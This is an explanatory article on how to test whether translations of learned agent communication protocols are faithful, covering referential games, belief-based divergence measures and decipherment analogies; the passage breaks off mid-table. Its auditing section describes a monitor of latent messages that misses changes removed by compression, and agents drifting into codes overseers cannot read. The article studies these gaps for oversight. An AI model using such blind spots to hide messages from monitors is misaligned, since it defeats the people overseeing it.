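# How to check that a translation of a learned agent protocol is faithful

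## What a learned protocol is and what translating it involves

A learned protocol is a code that AI agents develop during training, without a designer specifying it, and use to send each other messages. The agents are usually neural networks. Each sees only part of a situation, which is not enough to solve the task alone, and training rewards the agents for solving it together. Under those conditions, a working code often emerges. Researchers call the study of such codes emergent communication. Peters (2025), in *Humanlike Emergent Language in Multi-Agent Systems*, traces it to the signalling games of the philosopher David Lewis (1969) and dates its rapid growth to 2016, when researchers took up reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a program tries actions and receives a numerical reward.

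A translator is any procedure or model that turns protocol messages into a human language. Its output is fluent if it reads naturally. It is faithful if it preserves what the message conveys between the agents, by a criterion the investigator has stated in advance. Faithfulness is harder to check than fluency, which any reader can judge from the translation alone.

### The referential game

Most experiments on learned protocols use some version of the referential game, in which a sender sees a target and a receiver must pick it out from several candidates using only the sender's message. The wrong candidates are called distractors. *Towards Test-Time Adaptation for Emergent Language under Complexity Shifts* (2026) still treats this old game as a standard benchmark.

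Lazaridou, Peysakhovich and Baroni (2016), in *Multi-Agent Cooperation and the Emergence of (Natural) Language*, built an early version with two neural networks and photographs of 463 kinds of thing. In each round, the program draws two photographs at random, such as a cat and a car, and makes one of them the target. The sender receives both photographs, target first, and emits one symbol from a vocabulary of 10 or 100. The receiver gets the symbol and the two photographs in random order, and picks a photograph. Both networks score 1 if it picks the target and 0 otherwise, and this score is their only supervision. The networks share no weights, and no symbol has a meaning at the start.

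At first the symbols carry no information, and the receiver wins about half its games by chance. Training makes the choices that led to a win more probable. Suppose the sender happens to use symbol 7 slightly more often when the target is a cat, and the receiver happens to respond by pointing to the cat. Both tendencies get a little stronger. Each then makes the other more likely to lead to a win, so a chance association becomes a convention. After 50,000 training games, every pair of networks won at least 99 percent of its test games.

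Nothing in this process favours English. The reward depends only on whether the receiver pointed to the target, so swapping symbols 3 and 7 in both the sender's output and the receiver's input changes no game's outcome. A code with ten symbols in ten different uses has 10! = 3,628,800 possible labellings, all with the same reward, and chance events early in training determine which one the agents use. As Denamganaï (2026) notes in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, Lewis had already made the point that a signal has no meaning beyond the habit of use its sender and receiver have come to agree on.

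The reward also does not determine which concepts the symbols stand for, and unfamiliar concepts are a bigger problem for translation than odd labels. In the same game, one of Lazaridou and colleagues' sender designs used 58 of its 100 symbols and won 100 percent of the time, while another used two symbols and won 99 percent. The two symbols seemed to stand, roughly, for living and non-living things. But the sender saw both pictures, and its choice of symbol must have depended on the distractor as well as the target. If it had depended on the target alone, the target and distractor would have had the same symbol in at least half of all games, the receiver would have had to guess in those, and the pair could have won no more than 75 percent. A meaning like "the more animal-like of the two" would fit better, though the published figures do not show which comparison the sender made. Translating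 the symbol as "living thing" is natural in English but leaves out part of what it conveyed.

### High scores from an unreadable code

By 2017 several groups had reported that agents were developing languages people could interpret. Kottur, Moura and colleagues investigated when this happens in *Natural Language Does Not Emerge 'Naturally' in Multi-Agent Dialog* (2017). Their world held 64 objects, one for each combination of four colours, four shapes and four styles. One agent, the answerer, saw an object. The other, the questioner, was given a task hidden from the answerer, such as "find the colour and the shape". They exchanged single symbols over two rounds, and then the questioner guessed the two attributes. The experimenters trained the agents on 80 percent of the objects and kept the rest for testing.

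With 64 symbols for each agent, the pair got every training object right. The answerer mostly ignored the questions and sent a pair of symbols that identified the whole object. For example, both "14, 31" and "40, 1" stood for a filled red triangle, and neither 14 nor 31 meant anything on its own. The agents had no established symbol pairs for objects absent from training, and success on those objects fell to 25.6 percent, compared with about 6 percent for blind guessing.

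Kottur and colleagues then cut the vocabularies to three symbols for the questioner, enough for one per attribute, and twelve for the answerer, enough for one per value. The agents did not use them that way, and the answerer's second symbol had no meaning apart from its first. Single symbols lined up with single attributes only when the experimenters left the answerer four symbols and erased its memory between rounds. Success on new objects then rose to 74.4 percent. A plain word list still could not translate the protocol, because 1 meant "triangle" after a question about shape and "blue" after a question about colour.

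All three codes scored 100 percent on the training objects, so an investigator can't use task success to tell a codebook from a readable language. *The Efficiency Attenuation Phenomenon* (2026) later reported a result consistent with this. A classifier that tried to recover an agent's situation from its learned symbols was right 58 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent by chance and 100 percent for a human-designed code. A better classifier might recover more, so 58 percent is a lower bound, but it fits a code that carries useful information in a form people would not have picked.

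### Four kinds of message

Discrete symbols are the most language-like case. In *Unsupervised Translation of Emergent Communication* (Levy, Paradise and colleagues, 2025), each message was six symbols long, drawn from a set of 64, which allows about 69 billion different messages. An investigator can count such symbols and look for patterns in their order. But a dictionary made for one pair of agents may be useless for the next. Levy and colleagues trained agents several times, in some cases changing only the random starting values, and found that how well an item translated in one protocol did not predict how well it translated in another. They take this as a sign that each training run produces its own protocol. The evidence is indirect, but it is what we would expect from the relabelling argument.

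Other agents exchange continuous vectors, which are lists of real numbers. *Translating Neuralese* (Andreas, Dragan and Klein, 2017) gave these messages the nickname "neuralese". In one of the paper's games, two simulated cars meet at a crossing, each invisible to the other, and exchange vectors to avoid a crash. The vectors might encode a car's exact coordinates at every step, or only the moments when it enters and leaves the crossing. Someone watching the cars pass safely cannot tell which. Such vectors rarely repeat exactly, so the translator has no ready-made words to start from.

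In the third kind, one language model passes part of its internal state directly to another, without writing text. *Beyond tokens* (Liu, 2026) surveys eighteen such methods. Some send embeddings (the vectors that stand for words at a model's input), some hidden states (the vectors between its layers), and some the key-value cache (a store of intermediate results that the model consults as it writes). *Enabling Agents to Communicate Entirely in Latent Space* (2025), for example, feeds one agent's last hidden states into another agent's input. Often there is no underlying text that one could read instead. *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication gives 94% CacheBack* (2026) points out that some positions in these messages exist only as vectors, with no corresponding word or word fragment.

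There is a further trap with internal states, which is that the receiver may not be using them. Wu, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Draft-KV*, took existing methods and replaced each message with one that belonged to an unrelated question. Across five combinations of method and dataset, accuracy moved by at most 0.60 percentage points, even where the communication system as a whole had added 15.44 points. Most of the benefit came from the trained connection between the models, whatever passed through it. A translator could describe the contents of such a message correctly and still give a false picture of what passed between the agents. (Wu and colleagues' own method does make the receiver depend on the content.)

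Messages of this third kind are still mostly confined to the laboratory. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) says that deployed multi-agent systems coordinate only in natural language. But wording that begins as English can drift until it is no longer readable. In *GlossoGen*, Stengel-Eskin, Sander and colleagues (2026) had language models cooperate in a fictional emergency where every character of a message took up time. In one run, "@L12gA" came to stand for an instruction to sound a gentle tone near all six faces of a cube-shaped patient for 12 seconds, starting from the left. That message is recognizable as code, but Baronchelli (2026), in *Neuralese in plain English*, warns that agents can also give ordinary English words shared meanings of their own, in which case nothing in the text shows that a translation is needed.

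### What makes translation hard

Translators between human languages rely on bilingual speakers and on parallel data, meaning pairs of texts in two languages with the same content, but a new protocol has neither. Andreas and colleagues propose matching messages by the beliefs they induce in a listener. They object to creating parallel data by pairing the messages that people and agents send in identical situations, because the paired messages may not serve the same purpose. At the crossing, for example, a person might announce "going in now" where the agent sends its coordinates.

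Mismatched concepts are harder to repair because more data does not remove them. English has no word for half of an object's codebook entry, or for a symbol whose meaning depends on the one before it. Translating these accurately takes a clumsy paraphrase, and a model that learned English from ordinary sentences will tend to choose a neater phrase that is wrong.

The resulting errors appear in fluent English. Levy and colleagues trained their translator on English picture captions, and its output reads like captions. It usually names the main objects in the picture the sender saw but misses finer details. A reader who has only the English cannot tell which details came from the message and which from the habits of caption writers.

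Denamganaï measured a similar weakness in natural language autoencoders, in which one model describes a language model's internal state in English and another reconstructs the state from that description. A second language model, acting as judge, read the description and had to pick the true account of a conversation from among fluent alternatives that each contained one or two false claims. On a scale where 0 is the judge's performance with shuffled descriptions and 100 is perfect, the judge scored 12 for one monitored model and about 25 for another. It scored between 92 and 100 when it read the conversation itself. The descriptions conveyed the topic but lost most of the detail needed to tell the true account from a nearly true one. They describe one model's internal state rather than a message between two models, so the figures apply to protocols only by analogy, but the translator's task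 is much the same.

### Ancient scripts, whales and agents

People who decipher ancient scripts or study animal calls have worked on unknown codes for much longer than researchers who study agent protocols, and their standards of proof are worth borrowing. Investigators can do different things with an agent protocol than with a script or an animal call.

| | Ancient scripts | Whale recordings | Agent protocols |
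| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Size of the corpus | Fixed and often small; grows only when someone finds more | Can be large, but every addition costs fieldwork | As large as the computing budget allows |
| Does the investigator know the situation of each message? | Seldom; the object and the place of the find give hints | In part: time and place, sometimes the caller and its behaviour | Yes, if someone logged it |
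| Can the investigator question the speakers? | No | No | Language models, yes, though the answer is one more claim to check; small networks, no |
| Can the investigator alter a message and watch the effect? | No; no original reader is left to react | Sometimes, by playing altered sounds to the animals | Yes, by rerunning the agents |

The last column shows the investigator's main advantage. The platform that Stengel-Eskin and colleagues built records every message and action, can replay a run from any point, and lets the experimenter edit one message and observe the result. An epigrapher can't do any of this with a damaged tablet. Investigators can sometimes inspect the agents' internals too. If the network is small, they can compute the exact probability of each message in each situation, whereas a researcher studying whale calls has to estimate it from the available sightings.

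This holds only with the right access. Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' agents invented codes when they ran on proprietary models, and outsiders can log and rerun such agents but cannot inspect their internals. A rerun must also use the same trained agents with the same histories, because a newly trained pair produces a new protocol, and evidence about that protocol is not evidence about the original.

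### The running example

A small protocol can show how each check works. The target is one of four objects, each chosen equally often: a red circle, a red square, a blue circle or a blue square. The sender has two messages, K and M. It sends K with probability 0.9 when the target is red and 0.1 when the target is blue, and otherwise sends M. The target's shape does not affect which message it sends.

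The code helps the receiver distinguish colors but not shapes. If the receiver must choose between a red object and a blue one, and picks red on K and blue on M, it is right nine times in ten. If it must choose between the red circle and the red square, it can only guess. A translator might render K as "red", "probably red", or "a red circle". All three are good English, and someone who watched a few games in which the target happened to be the red circle could easily believe the last one.

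There are three main kinds of evidence for choosing among such translations. Distributional evidence is how often signs occur and which other signs they appear with, without knowledge of what they refer to. Here it would include the fact that K and M each make up half of all messages. An anchor is a message whose meaning the investigator knows independently of the translation, for example from a bilingual inscription or a log of what the sender saw. In a predictive test, the investigator uses the translation to forecast messages or actions that played no part in making it, then compares the forecast with what the agents do.

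## Decide what the translation must preserve

An investigator can judge a translation only against a standard. "A red circle" is a bad translation of K if the translation must preserve what K reveals about the target, but it does no harm if all that matters is that the receiver picks a red circle over a blue one. Investigators do best to choose the standard before looking at any translations, because afterwards they can too easily settle on a standard that their favourite translation happens to meet.

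### Beliefs and actions

Andreas and colleagues describe two candidates for the meaning a translation must preserve. The belief criterion defines a message's meaning as the probabilities a listener who receives it should give to the situations the sender might be in. The action criterion defines it as the behaviour the message produces in the listener.

These can disagree, even though a listener with the right beliefs will usually act well. Andreas and colleagues give an example. In their game, the sender is assigned one of three shapes, and the receiver must pull a lever marked "large" or "small" to match the shape's size. One language has a separate word for each shape. The other has only "few" and "many", for the number of sides. The few-sided shape is large. Of the two many-sided shapes, the hexagon is large and the other is small.

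A translator putting "hexagon" into the language with two words should choose "many" under the belief criterion. The listener then divides its belief between the two many-sided shapes, one of which is the true target, but does not know which lever to pull. Under the action criterion, the translator should choose "few", because a listener who hears "few" always pulls "large", which is correct, though the listener falsely believes that the target is the few-sided shape.

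The conflict would disappear if the second language had a word for hexagons. Learned protocols seldom match English that closely, so a translator will face the same choice in practice. Andreas and colleagues chose the belief criterion because they wanted people to form true beliefs about how the agents work, and then asked how much this would reduce performance.

### Measuring a difference in belief

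Let s be the sender's situation, c the context (whatever the listener can already see) and m a message. The induced belief is

β(s | m, c) = p(m | s) · p(s, c) / Σ p(m | s′) · p(s′, c)

This formula is Bayes' rule, where p(m | s) is the probability that the sender sends m in situation s, and p(s, c) is the probability that s and c occur together. Dividing by the sum over every situation s′ the sender could be in makes the results add up to 1. For message K in the running example, with no further context, each red object gets 0.9 × 0.25 = 0.225 and each blue one 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.025. The four values add up to 0.5, and dividing by that total gives 0.45 for each red object and 0.05 for each blue one.

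The formula gives the belief a listener ought to have. The agents need not calculate this belief, and a real listener may get it wrong.

A signal's meaning can depend on its context. Male vervet monkeys in South Africa give much the same bark at ground predators and in fights between groups. Deshpande, van de Waal and Zuberbühler (2023), in *Context-dependent alarm responses in wild vervet monkeys*, played recorded barks to eight females, once while their group was fighting another some distance away and once when it was quiet. The females spent less time looking towards the loudspeaker and less time alert during the fights. The sample is small and both recordings came from one male, but a translator who always wrote "predator!" would probably be wrong for one of the two contexts.

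A good translation must therefore match the original across contexts. Andreas and colleagues measure the mismatch between a message m and a candidate translation t as

q(m, t) = E[ KL( β(· | m, c) ‖ β(· | t, c) ) ]

The second β is the belief that t induces in someone who knows how English speakers use it in the same game. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities lies from another:

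KL(P ‖ Q) = Σ P(s) · ln( P(s) / Q(s) )

P is the belief from the original message and Q is the belief from the translation. The result is 0 if they are identical and grows as they differ more. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. E is an average over contexts, weighting each combination of s and c in proportion to p(s, c) · p(m | s) · p(t | s). A combination therefore counts for more if it is common, if the agent would be likely to send m there, and if a person would be likely to say t there. The best translation is the t with the lowest q.

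The order of P and Q matters. If the translation rules out a situation that the original leaves open, Q(s) is 0 where P(s) is not, and the divergence is infinite. A translation that is too cautious is penalized much less.

### Five translations of K

Suppose that English "red", as people use it in this game, induces the beliefs 0.475, 0.475, 0.025 and 0.025 for the red circle, red square, blue circle and blue square. Its divergence from K is then

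0.9 × ln(0.45 / 0.475) + 0.1 × ln(0.05 / 0.025) ≈ −0.049 + 0.069 ≈ 0.02 nats.

The table gives the same calculation for other candidates, assuming people use "circle" as reliably as "red". The last column is the reward a listener loses after K when it must choose between a red and a blue object of the same shape, with 1 point for a correct choice.

| English for K | Belief in red circle, red square, blue circle, blue square | Divergence from K (nats) | Guaranteed limit on lost reward | Reward lost in the colour choice |
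| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "probably red" | 0.45, 0.45, 0.05, 0.05 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "red" | 0.475, 0.475, 0.025, 0.025 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0 |
| "an object" | 0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| "a red circle" | 0.9025, 0.0475, 0.0475, 0.0025 | 0.85 | none | 0 |
| "circle" | 0.475, 0.025, 0.475, 0.025 | 1.20 | none | 0.40 |

Of the 1.20 nats for "circle", 0.37 come from leaving out the colour and 0.83 from adding a made-up shape. "A red circle" gets the colour nearly right but still has the 0.83 for the shape, so by the belief criterion it is a worse translation than "an object", which conveys nothing.

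"A red circle" is as good a translation as "probably red" by the action criterion, at least when the two objects have the same shape. If the choice is between a red square and a blue circle, a listener who has heard "a red circle" has no reason to prefer either and will be right half the time, compared with nine times in ten for a listener who understands K. Results from the action criterion therefore hold only for the tasks tested.

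### The guarantee about reward

The fourth column of the table comes from a theorem by Andreas and colleagues. If q(m, t) is at most D, a listener who receives t instead of m loses at most √(2D) in expected reward.

The proof uses the total variation distance δ, the largest gap between the probabilities that two beliefs give to any one event. By Pinsker's inequality, δ is at most √(KL/2), and its average over contexts is at most √(D/2). If rewards lie between 0 and 1, switching from the original's belief to the translation's changes an action's expected reward by at most δ. So the action that the original message would have prompted loses at most δ under the translation's belief. The listener picks an action that is at least as good under that belief, and switching back to the original's belief lowers its expected reward by at most another δ. The total loss is at most 2δ, which averages over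 contexts to at most 2√(D/2) = √(2D).

For "red", the limit is √(2 × 0.0207), or about 0.20. For "circle", it is about 1.55, which is useless because a reward between 0 and 1 can't fall by more than 1. The guarantee is useless for any D of 0.5 or more, and below that it is still loose. The distance δ between the beliefs from K and "red" is only 0.05, so the true limit is 0.10, and the listener loses nothing in the colour choice.

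The theorem depends on several assumptions:

- The listener is rational, in the sense that it takes the action with the highest expected reward given the induced belief.
- The reward lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the sender's situation, the listener's context and the action. With a wider range, the limit grows in proportion.
- The game consists of one message and one action.
- Contexts carry the same weight in q as in the expected reward. The proof takes this for granted. It holds if the context is unrelated to the messages, but not in general.

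A second theorem covers people who play differently. Some drivers might report their position on the map and others their position relative to the crossing. If the groups share no phrases and one group's phrases match the agents' messages exactly, minimizing q selects that group's phrases, however rare they are. A conventional translation system would choose the phrase people use most often in the situations where agents send m, even if it is something like "not sure".

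### What the method achieved in 2017

The exact value of q needs a sum over every possible situation and context, so Andreas and colleagues estimated it from random samples. They trained one model to predict which messages agents send in each situation and another to predict what people say, then searched a fixed list of English words and phrases for the lowest q. (Later methods do without parallel data in other ways.)

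Andreas and colleagues tried this on three games. In the colour game, the sender had to indicate one of two colours, and the English candidates were single words from a large online survey of colour names. The bird game used photographs and the 50 most common two-word phrases in people's descriptions of them. For the driving game, the one with two cars at a crossing, they paid pairs of online workers to play on an 8-by-8 grid. They told the workers that they were driving in thick fog and could exchange messages of one to three words. They recorded 382 games with more than 2,000 messages, and kept 100 games for testing.

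In the paper's test of whether a translation conveyed the right belief, a listener received the translated message and two situations, and had to pick the one the sender had been in. Random guessing would score 0.50. The published scores for English come from a simple statistical model used in place of a human listener, which scored how well the words fitted each situation. According to the paper, the model matched the judgments of real people 83 percent of the time for colours and 77 percent for birds and for driving. The same three figures appear in the results as the model's scores on messages that people wrote, so they may measure how often it picked the situation a human speaker was describing, rather than how often it agreed with human readers of translations.

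The table compares belief matching with the conventional "direct" method, which picks the likeliest phrase for the situation.

| | Colours | Birds | Driving |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agent to agent, no translation | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.85 |
| Person to simulated listener, no translation | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.77 |
| Agent to simulated listener, direct | 0.72 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Agent to simulated listener, belief matching | 0.86 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
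| Person to agent, direct | 0.70 | 0.55 | 0.45 |
| Person to agent, belief matching | 0.73 | 0.60 | 0.61 |

Belief matching performed best in every comparison. In the colour game, the simulated listener did slightly better with translated agent messages than with messages from people. Andreas and colleagues suggest that the agents had found a better way to tell colours apart and that the translation preserved it.

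The driving results are much weaker. Agents that shared a protocol scored 35 points above chance, and the English translations of their messages scored 7. Most of what the messages conveyed was lost, either in translation or because the simulated listener could not use it.

A separate test measured whether translation helped an agent drive. One car replayed a person's recorded moves and messages, while an agent drove the other car and received translations of those messages.

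| | Average reward | Share of games completed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two agents with a shared protocol | 1.93 | 0.71 |
| Agent and replayed person, belief matching | 1.54 | 0.67 |
| Agent and replayed person, direct | 1.49 | 0.67 |
| Agent and replayed person, random translations | 1.35 | 0.64 |

Belief matching closed 0.19 of the 0.58-point gap between random translation and a shared protocol, about a third. It beat the direct method by 0.05, but the paper gives no margin of error. Some of the shortfall comes from using a recording, which cannot react to what the agent does. The test also covers only translation from English into the protocol, which is less useful than the reverse for somebody trying to read the agents' messages. The theorem doesn't cover this test, because a drive takes many steps.

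I take from this that belief matching beat the conventional method of the time, and that a method can have a sound criterion and still produce poor translations.

### Fluent, plausible and useful translations

How well the English reads has no effect on q. For one message in the colour game, the best-scoring words were "olive", "puke" and "pea". They give a fair idea of the colour, though they are not good prose.

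Fluency and accuracy can conflict. *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score* (Flamich, Vilar and colleagues, 2025) defines a translator as perfectly natural if nobody can tell its output as a whole from ordinary text in the target language. A program that ignores its input and prints random English sentences would qualify. A translator that keeps every detail, on the other hand, will produce some odd sentences. In the paper's example, the German "Meine Lehrerin ist nett" can become "My teacher is nice", which is natural but drops the fact that the teacher is a woman, or "My female teacher is nice", which keeps that fact but sounds strange. The paper proves that as the required naturalness increases, the best attainable accuracy never rises and can fall. A poor translator can still improve on both at once, so fluency doesn't count against a translation, but it doesn't show that the translation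 is accurate either.

Using a ready-made score from machine translation still involves choosing what to preserve. *Feeding Two Birds or Favoring One?* (2025) found that most popular scores favor accuracy over fluency, and that the standard procedure for comparing scores does too, because of the data it uses.

A plausible translation may not be faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, call an explanation of a language-processing model's decision plausible if it convinces people, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached that decision. They argue that people's opinions of an explanation's quality should play no part in judging whether it is faithful, because anyone who could judge that would not need the explanation. Likewise, readers who find "a red circle" a convincing translation of K have no way of knowing what K conveyed.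 People can still take part in a test like the state-guessing game, because their guesses are checked against the log of what the sender saw.

A translation can be useful without being faithful, even though usefulness is the most tempting substitute for faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate this with an imaginary system that highlights the words a model supposedly relied on. It highlights random meaningful words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon learn to distrust answers with highlighted punctuation, and their decisions improve, even though everything the highlighting tells them about the model's reasoning is false. "A red circle" similarly helps the listener choose the right colour but misinforms it about the shape.

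It is better to test whether an explanation helps people predict the model than whether it helps them do well at their own task. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes a version of this test in which an observer tries to predict a model's answer to a slightly altered question, with and without the explanation.

Jacovi and Goldberg also want researchers to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, because any explanation simpler than the model will fail somewhere. For translations, q offers a natural scale. Someone can check the claim that a translation is "faithful to within 0.02 nats, averaged over these contexts", but not the claim that it is simply "faithful".

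The belief criterion still leaves out what the message is for. K could be a report ("the target is probably red") or an instruction ("pick the red one"), and in this game both would induce the same belief and the same action. Whether any evidence could decide between them is a question for later. In human conversation, it is easy to see that a translation can keep a message's content and lose its purpose. Haznitrama and Oh (2026), in *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation*, had a language model check translated film dialogue against lists of requirements. All ten translation systems preserved literal content best, intent and tone less well, and social conventions such as politeness worst. One Korean translation scored well on a standard accuracy measure even though it turned a warm remark about the past into a cold one.

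### What the sender reveals and what the receiver takes

*Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) distinguishes two kinds of content in a message, which both criteria have so far treated as one. Informational content is what the message reveals about the world, which is the same as the induced belief. Functional content consists of the states of the world that make the message worth using for both sender and receiver.

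One of their cases has three equally likely states but only two signals. The sender uses the first signal for states 1 and 2, and the second for state 3. The receiver answers the first signal with an action that earns 7 points in state 1 and 4 in state 2. Without signals, its best policy would earn 4 points on average. From the first signal, the receiver learns that the state is 1 or 2, with equal probability. But in state 2 the pair earn no more than they would average without signals, so only state 1 gives them a reason to keep the convention, and the signal's functional content is therefore "state 1".

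The difference matters most if the sender might deceive. In another of their cases, males court females with a display. High-quality males always give it and low-quality males sometimes do, so half the displays a female sees come from high-quality males. By the belief criterion, the display means "I am as likely to be of low quality as high", which is accurate and deceives nobody. Its functional content is "I am of high quality", which is false whenever a low-quality male displays. A habitual lie doesn't count as a lie under the belief criterion, because the belief it induces already allows for how often the sender lies.

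Receivers may also ignore the information in a message, as Wu and colleagues found when they swapped messages between questions. *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?* (Zhang and Emu, 2026) therefore measures that information separately from the receiver's use of it.

### Matching the criterion to the purpose

Someone who wants to understand the agents should use the belief criterion. It favors "probably red" over "red" and penalizes invented detail even when the detail doesn't affect the score. The translator should be free to use clumsy English. The investigator should report q along with the contexts included in the average.

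For people who have to work alongside the agents, actions matter more. If a driver and an automated car are about to meet at a crossing, a translation is good if it reliably prevents a crash, even if it leaves other things out. The natural test is to compare the reward that mixed teams earn with the reward earned by teams that share a language. But a translator tuned to one task may learn to write "few" for "hexagon", and its users will discover the error when the task changes. A translation with a low q is safer in that case, because the limit of √(2D) applies to any task that meets the theorem's assumptions.

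Auditing is the hardest case. An auditor wants to know whether the agents are passing on something they shouldn't, which may not affect the task's reward, so the action criterion could miss it entirely. The belief criterion is the better starting point, but the average in q can hide what the auditor is looking for. If a translation is perfect in 99 out of 100 equally weighted contexts and off by 2 nats in the last, its q is 0.02, about the same as for translating K as "red". The weighting in q makes this worse, because contexts where people would hardly ever say t get little weight even if the agents often send m there.

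An auditor does better to list specific facts in advance and check each one. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrated Reading of Latent Reasoning and Communication*, built a system along these lines for language models that send each other internal states. It reads certain facts from the message and compares them with the facts implied by the sender's public statement. In an artificial test, it caught 93.1 percent of the messages that the experimenters had swapped, at a threshold meant to flag 5 percent of honest ones. But the system reads a compressed copy of each message, and Wang and colleagues show that it cannot detect changes that the compression removes. For an audit, the standard should name the facts that matter and set a limit for the worst context as well as the average. It should also include what the receiver does with the message, because a translation that preserves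 only the belief the message gives the receiver will make a regular liar look honest.

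## Find the units and read their statistics

In the four-object example, every message is a single symbol, so the units are obvious. A six-symbol message might be six words, three words of two symbols each, or one indivisible codebook entry. A translator who divides it in the wrong places will assign meanings to fragments that have none. The investigator can do much of the work of finding the units using only recorded messages.

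### Where one unit ends and the next begins

In the 1950s the linguist Zellig Harris proposed a procedure for finding word boundaries that people still use. *An Efficient, Probabilistically Sound Algorithm for Segmentation and Word Discovery* explains that he counted how many different sounds could follow each opening stretch of a sentence. The count is low inside a word and high at its end, so Harris placed a boundary where it peaked.

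Suppose a protocol has the four messages 1256, 1278, 3456 and 3478. After 1, only 2 ever follows. After 12, either 5 or 7 can follow, and after 125 only 6 can. The number of possible next symbols is therefore 1, 2, 1, and the peak marks a boundary after 12. The investigator now has four units (12, 34, 56 and 78) but doesn't know what any of them refers to.

Newer versions replace the count with entropy, a measure of unpredictability:

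H = −Σ p · log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible next symbol. The result is 0 bits if the next symbol is certain and 1 bit if two symbols are equally likely, so the values in the example are 0, 1, 0. *BabyLM's First Words* (2025) reports that cues of this kind, taken from models trained only to predict the next sound in human speech, were enough to locate word boundaries in many languages. A cruder method, byte-pair encoding, merges the most frequent pair of neighbouring symbols into one unit and repeats.

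Both methods assume that a unit is an unbroken run of symbols. Spanish verbs mostly fit that assumption because their endings follow the stem. Arabic verbs often don't, because their vowels are placed between the consonants of the root. In *Discovering Properties of Inflectional Morphology in Neural Emergent Communication*, Gilberti, Storks and Dai (2025) scored each segmentation by comparing how closely its units and single characters were tied to single attributes. A score above 1 means the units were tied more closely, which counts as success. The methods succeeded on up to 76 percent of the Spanish samples and at most 8 percent of the Arabic ones. The agent protocols the researchers trained fell at various points between the two patterns.

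As a control, they assigned messages to meanings at random. The entropy method still scored 3.4 and byte-pair encoding 8.3, while an artificial code with real but interleaved structure scored only 0.5 and 0.8 with the same two methods. An investigator who segments a protocol should therefore also segment a randomized version of it.

If someone has logged the situations, the investigator can look for units and meanings together. Boldt and Mortensen (2025), in *Morpheme Induction for Emergent Language*, do this using mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one thing gives about another. Their program finds the stretch of symbols and the set of attributes that go together most strongly, records the pair, deletes it from the corpus and repeats. In one game it paired the symbol 32 with "circle" and the sequence 3, 6 with "not gray". The average unit length in their five protocols ranged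 from 1.5 to 3.1 symbols, so a dictionary with one entry per symbol would have been wrong for all of them. Learned protocols have no known correct units and meanings to compare against, so Boldt and Mortensen could check the program only on artificial codes and human languages. *Lewis's Signaling Game as beta-VAE For Natural Word Lengths and Segments* (2023) reports the same difficulty with Harris's boundaries.

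### Counts, positions and substitutions

After finding the units, the investigator can count them. In the running example, K and M each make up half the messages, so the entropy is 1 bit per message. This is the most information a message could convey on average. The actual amount is about 0.53 bits, because the sender picks the less usual message for a given situation one time in ten. Messages chosen by coin toss would also have an entropy of 1 bit, even though they would convey no information.

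Levy and colleagues included a baseline of random messages in their picture games. These messages used every available symbol and had an entropy of 14.3, compared with between 6.8 and 9.3 for trained agents. The random messages therefore scored highest on both symbol use and entropy, even though they were useless for communication.

A unit's position and the units that can replace it also give clues to its meaning. In the four-message protocol, 12 and 34 occur only at the start and can replace each other before either ending. Likewise, 56 and 78 occur only at the end and can replace each other after either beginning. Each pair plausibly covers one attribute, such as colour or shape, but we can't tell which from the messages.

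### Kober's word sets and Ventris's grid

Linear B, a script on clay tablets from Bronze Age Crete and mainland Greece, shows how far such guesses can go. Its scribes separated words with small strokes. It has about 90 phonetic signs, too many for an alphabet and far too few for a system with a sign for every word, so each sign probably stood for a syllable. In the 1940s the American classicist Alice Kober found sets of words that began alike and ended in three different ways. Here are two such sets, with numbers in place of the signs:

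| | Short form | First longer form | Second longer form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Set A | 1-2-3 | 1-2-4-5 | 1-2-4-6 |
| Set B | 7-8-9 | 7-8-10-5 | 7-8-10-6 |

Suppose that each sign writes a consonant and the vowel after it, and that the unchanging part of each word ends in a consonant. The sign for that consonant must also include the first vowel of the ending. When the ending changes, the sign changes, though the consonant stays the same. So signs 3 and 4 share a consonant, and so do 9 and 10. Signs 3 and 9 start the same ending and therefore share a vowel, as do 4 and 10. This gives a small grid:

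| | Vowel I | Vowel II |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consonant I | 3 | 4 |
| Consonant II | 9 | 10 |

By 1948 Kober had placed ten signs in a grid of five consonants and two vowels. This reduced ten unknown syllables to seven unknown sounds, so any correct guess about one sign would help with several others. But even if she had known which seven sounds they were, she could have assigned them in 5! × 2! = 240 ways, all consistent with the grid.

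The English architect Michael Ventris extended the grid to most of the common signs. He also used the position of signs within words. A sign that is common at the start of words and rare elsewhere is probably a bare vowel, because inside a word most vowels follow a consonant and share its sign. In 1952 he guessed that some of Kober's sets were the names of Cretan towns. Set A became *ko-no-so* (Knossos), with *ko-no-si-jo* and *ko-no-si-ja* as the masculine and feminine adjectives for someone or something from there. Set B was *ru-ki-to*, the town of Lyktos. These names gave sound values to their signs, and when the grid was used to extend those values to other signs, the result was Greek. The values were later tested on a newly found tablet.

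Kober had thought the sets were the cases of a noun, and Ventris had expected the language to be related to Etruscan. Both were wrong. The grid remained valid because it depended on neither idea, but it would have fit a wrong reading equally well.

### Measuring structure in agent protocols

Researchers who study agent protocols usually measure how compositional a code is, meaning how far the parts of a message stand for parts of its meaning. These measures require a log of what the sender saw, so they can't be computed from sign counts alone.

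The most common one is topographic similarity, which is the correlation between differences in meaning and differences in messages. The calculation takes every pair of situations, counts the attributes that differ, and counts the edits needed to turn one message into the other. It then correlates the two lists, normally by rank. Consider two codes for the four objects:

| Object | Plain code | Matching code |
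| --- | --- | --- |
| Red circle | 00 | 00 |
| Red square | 01 | 01 |
| Blue circle | 10 | 11 |
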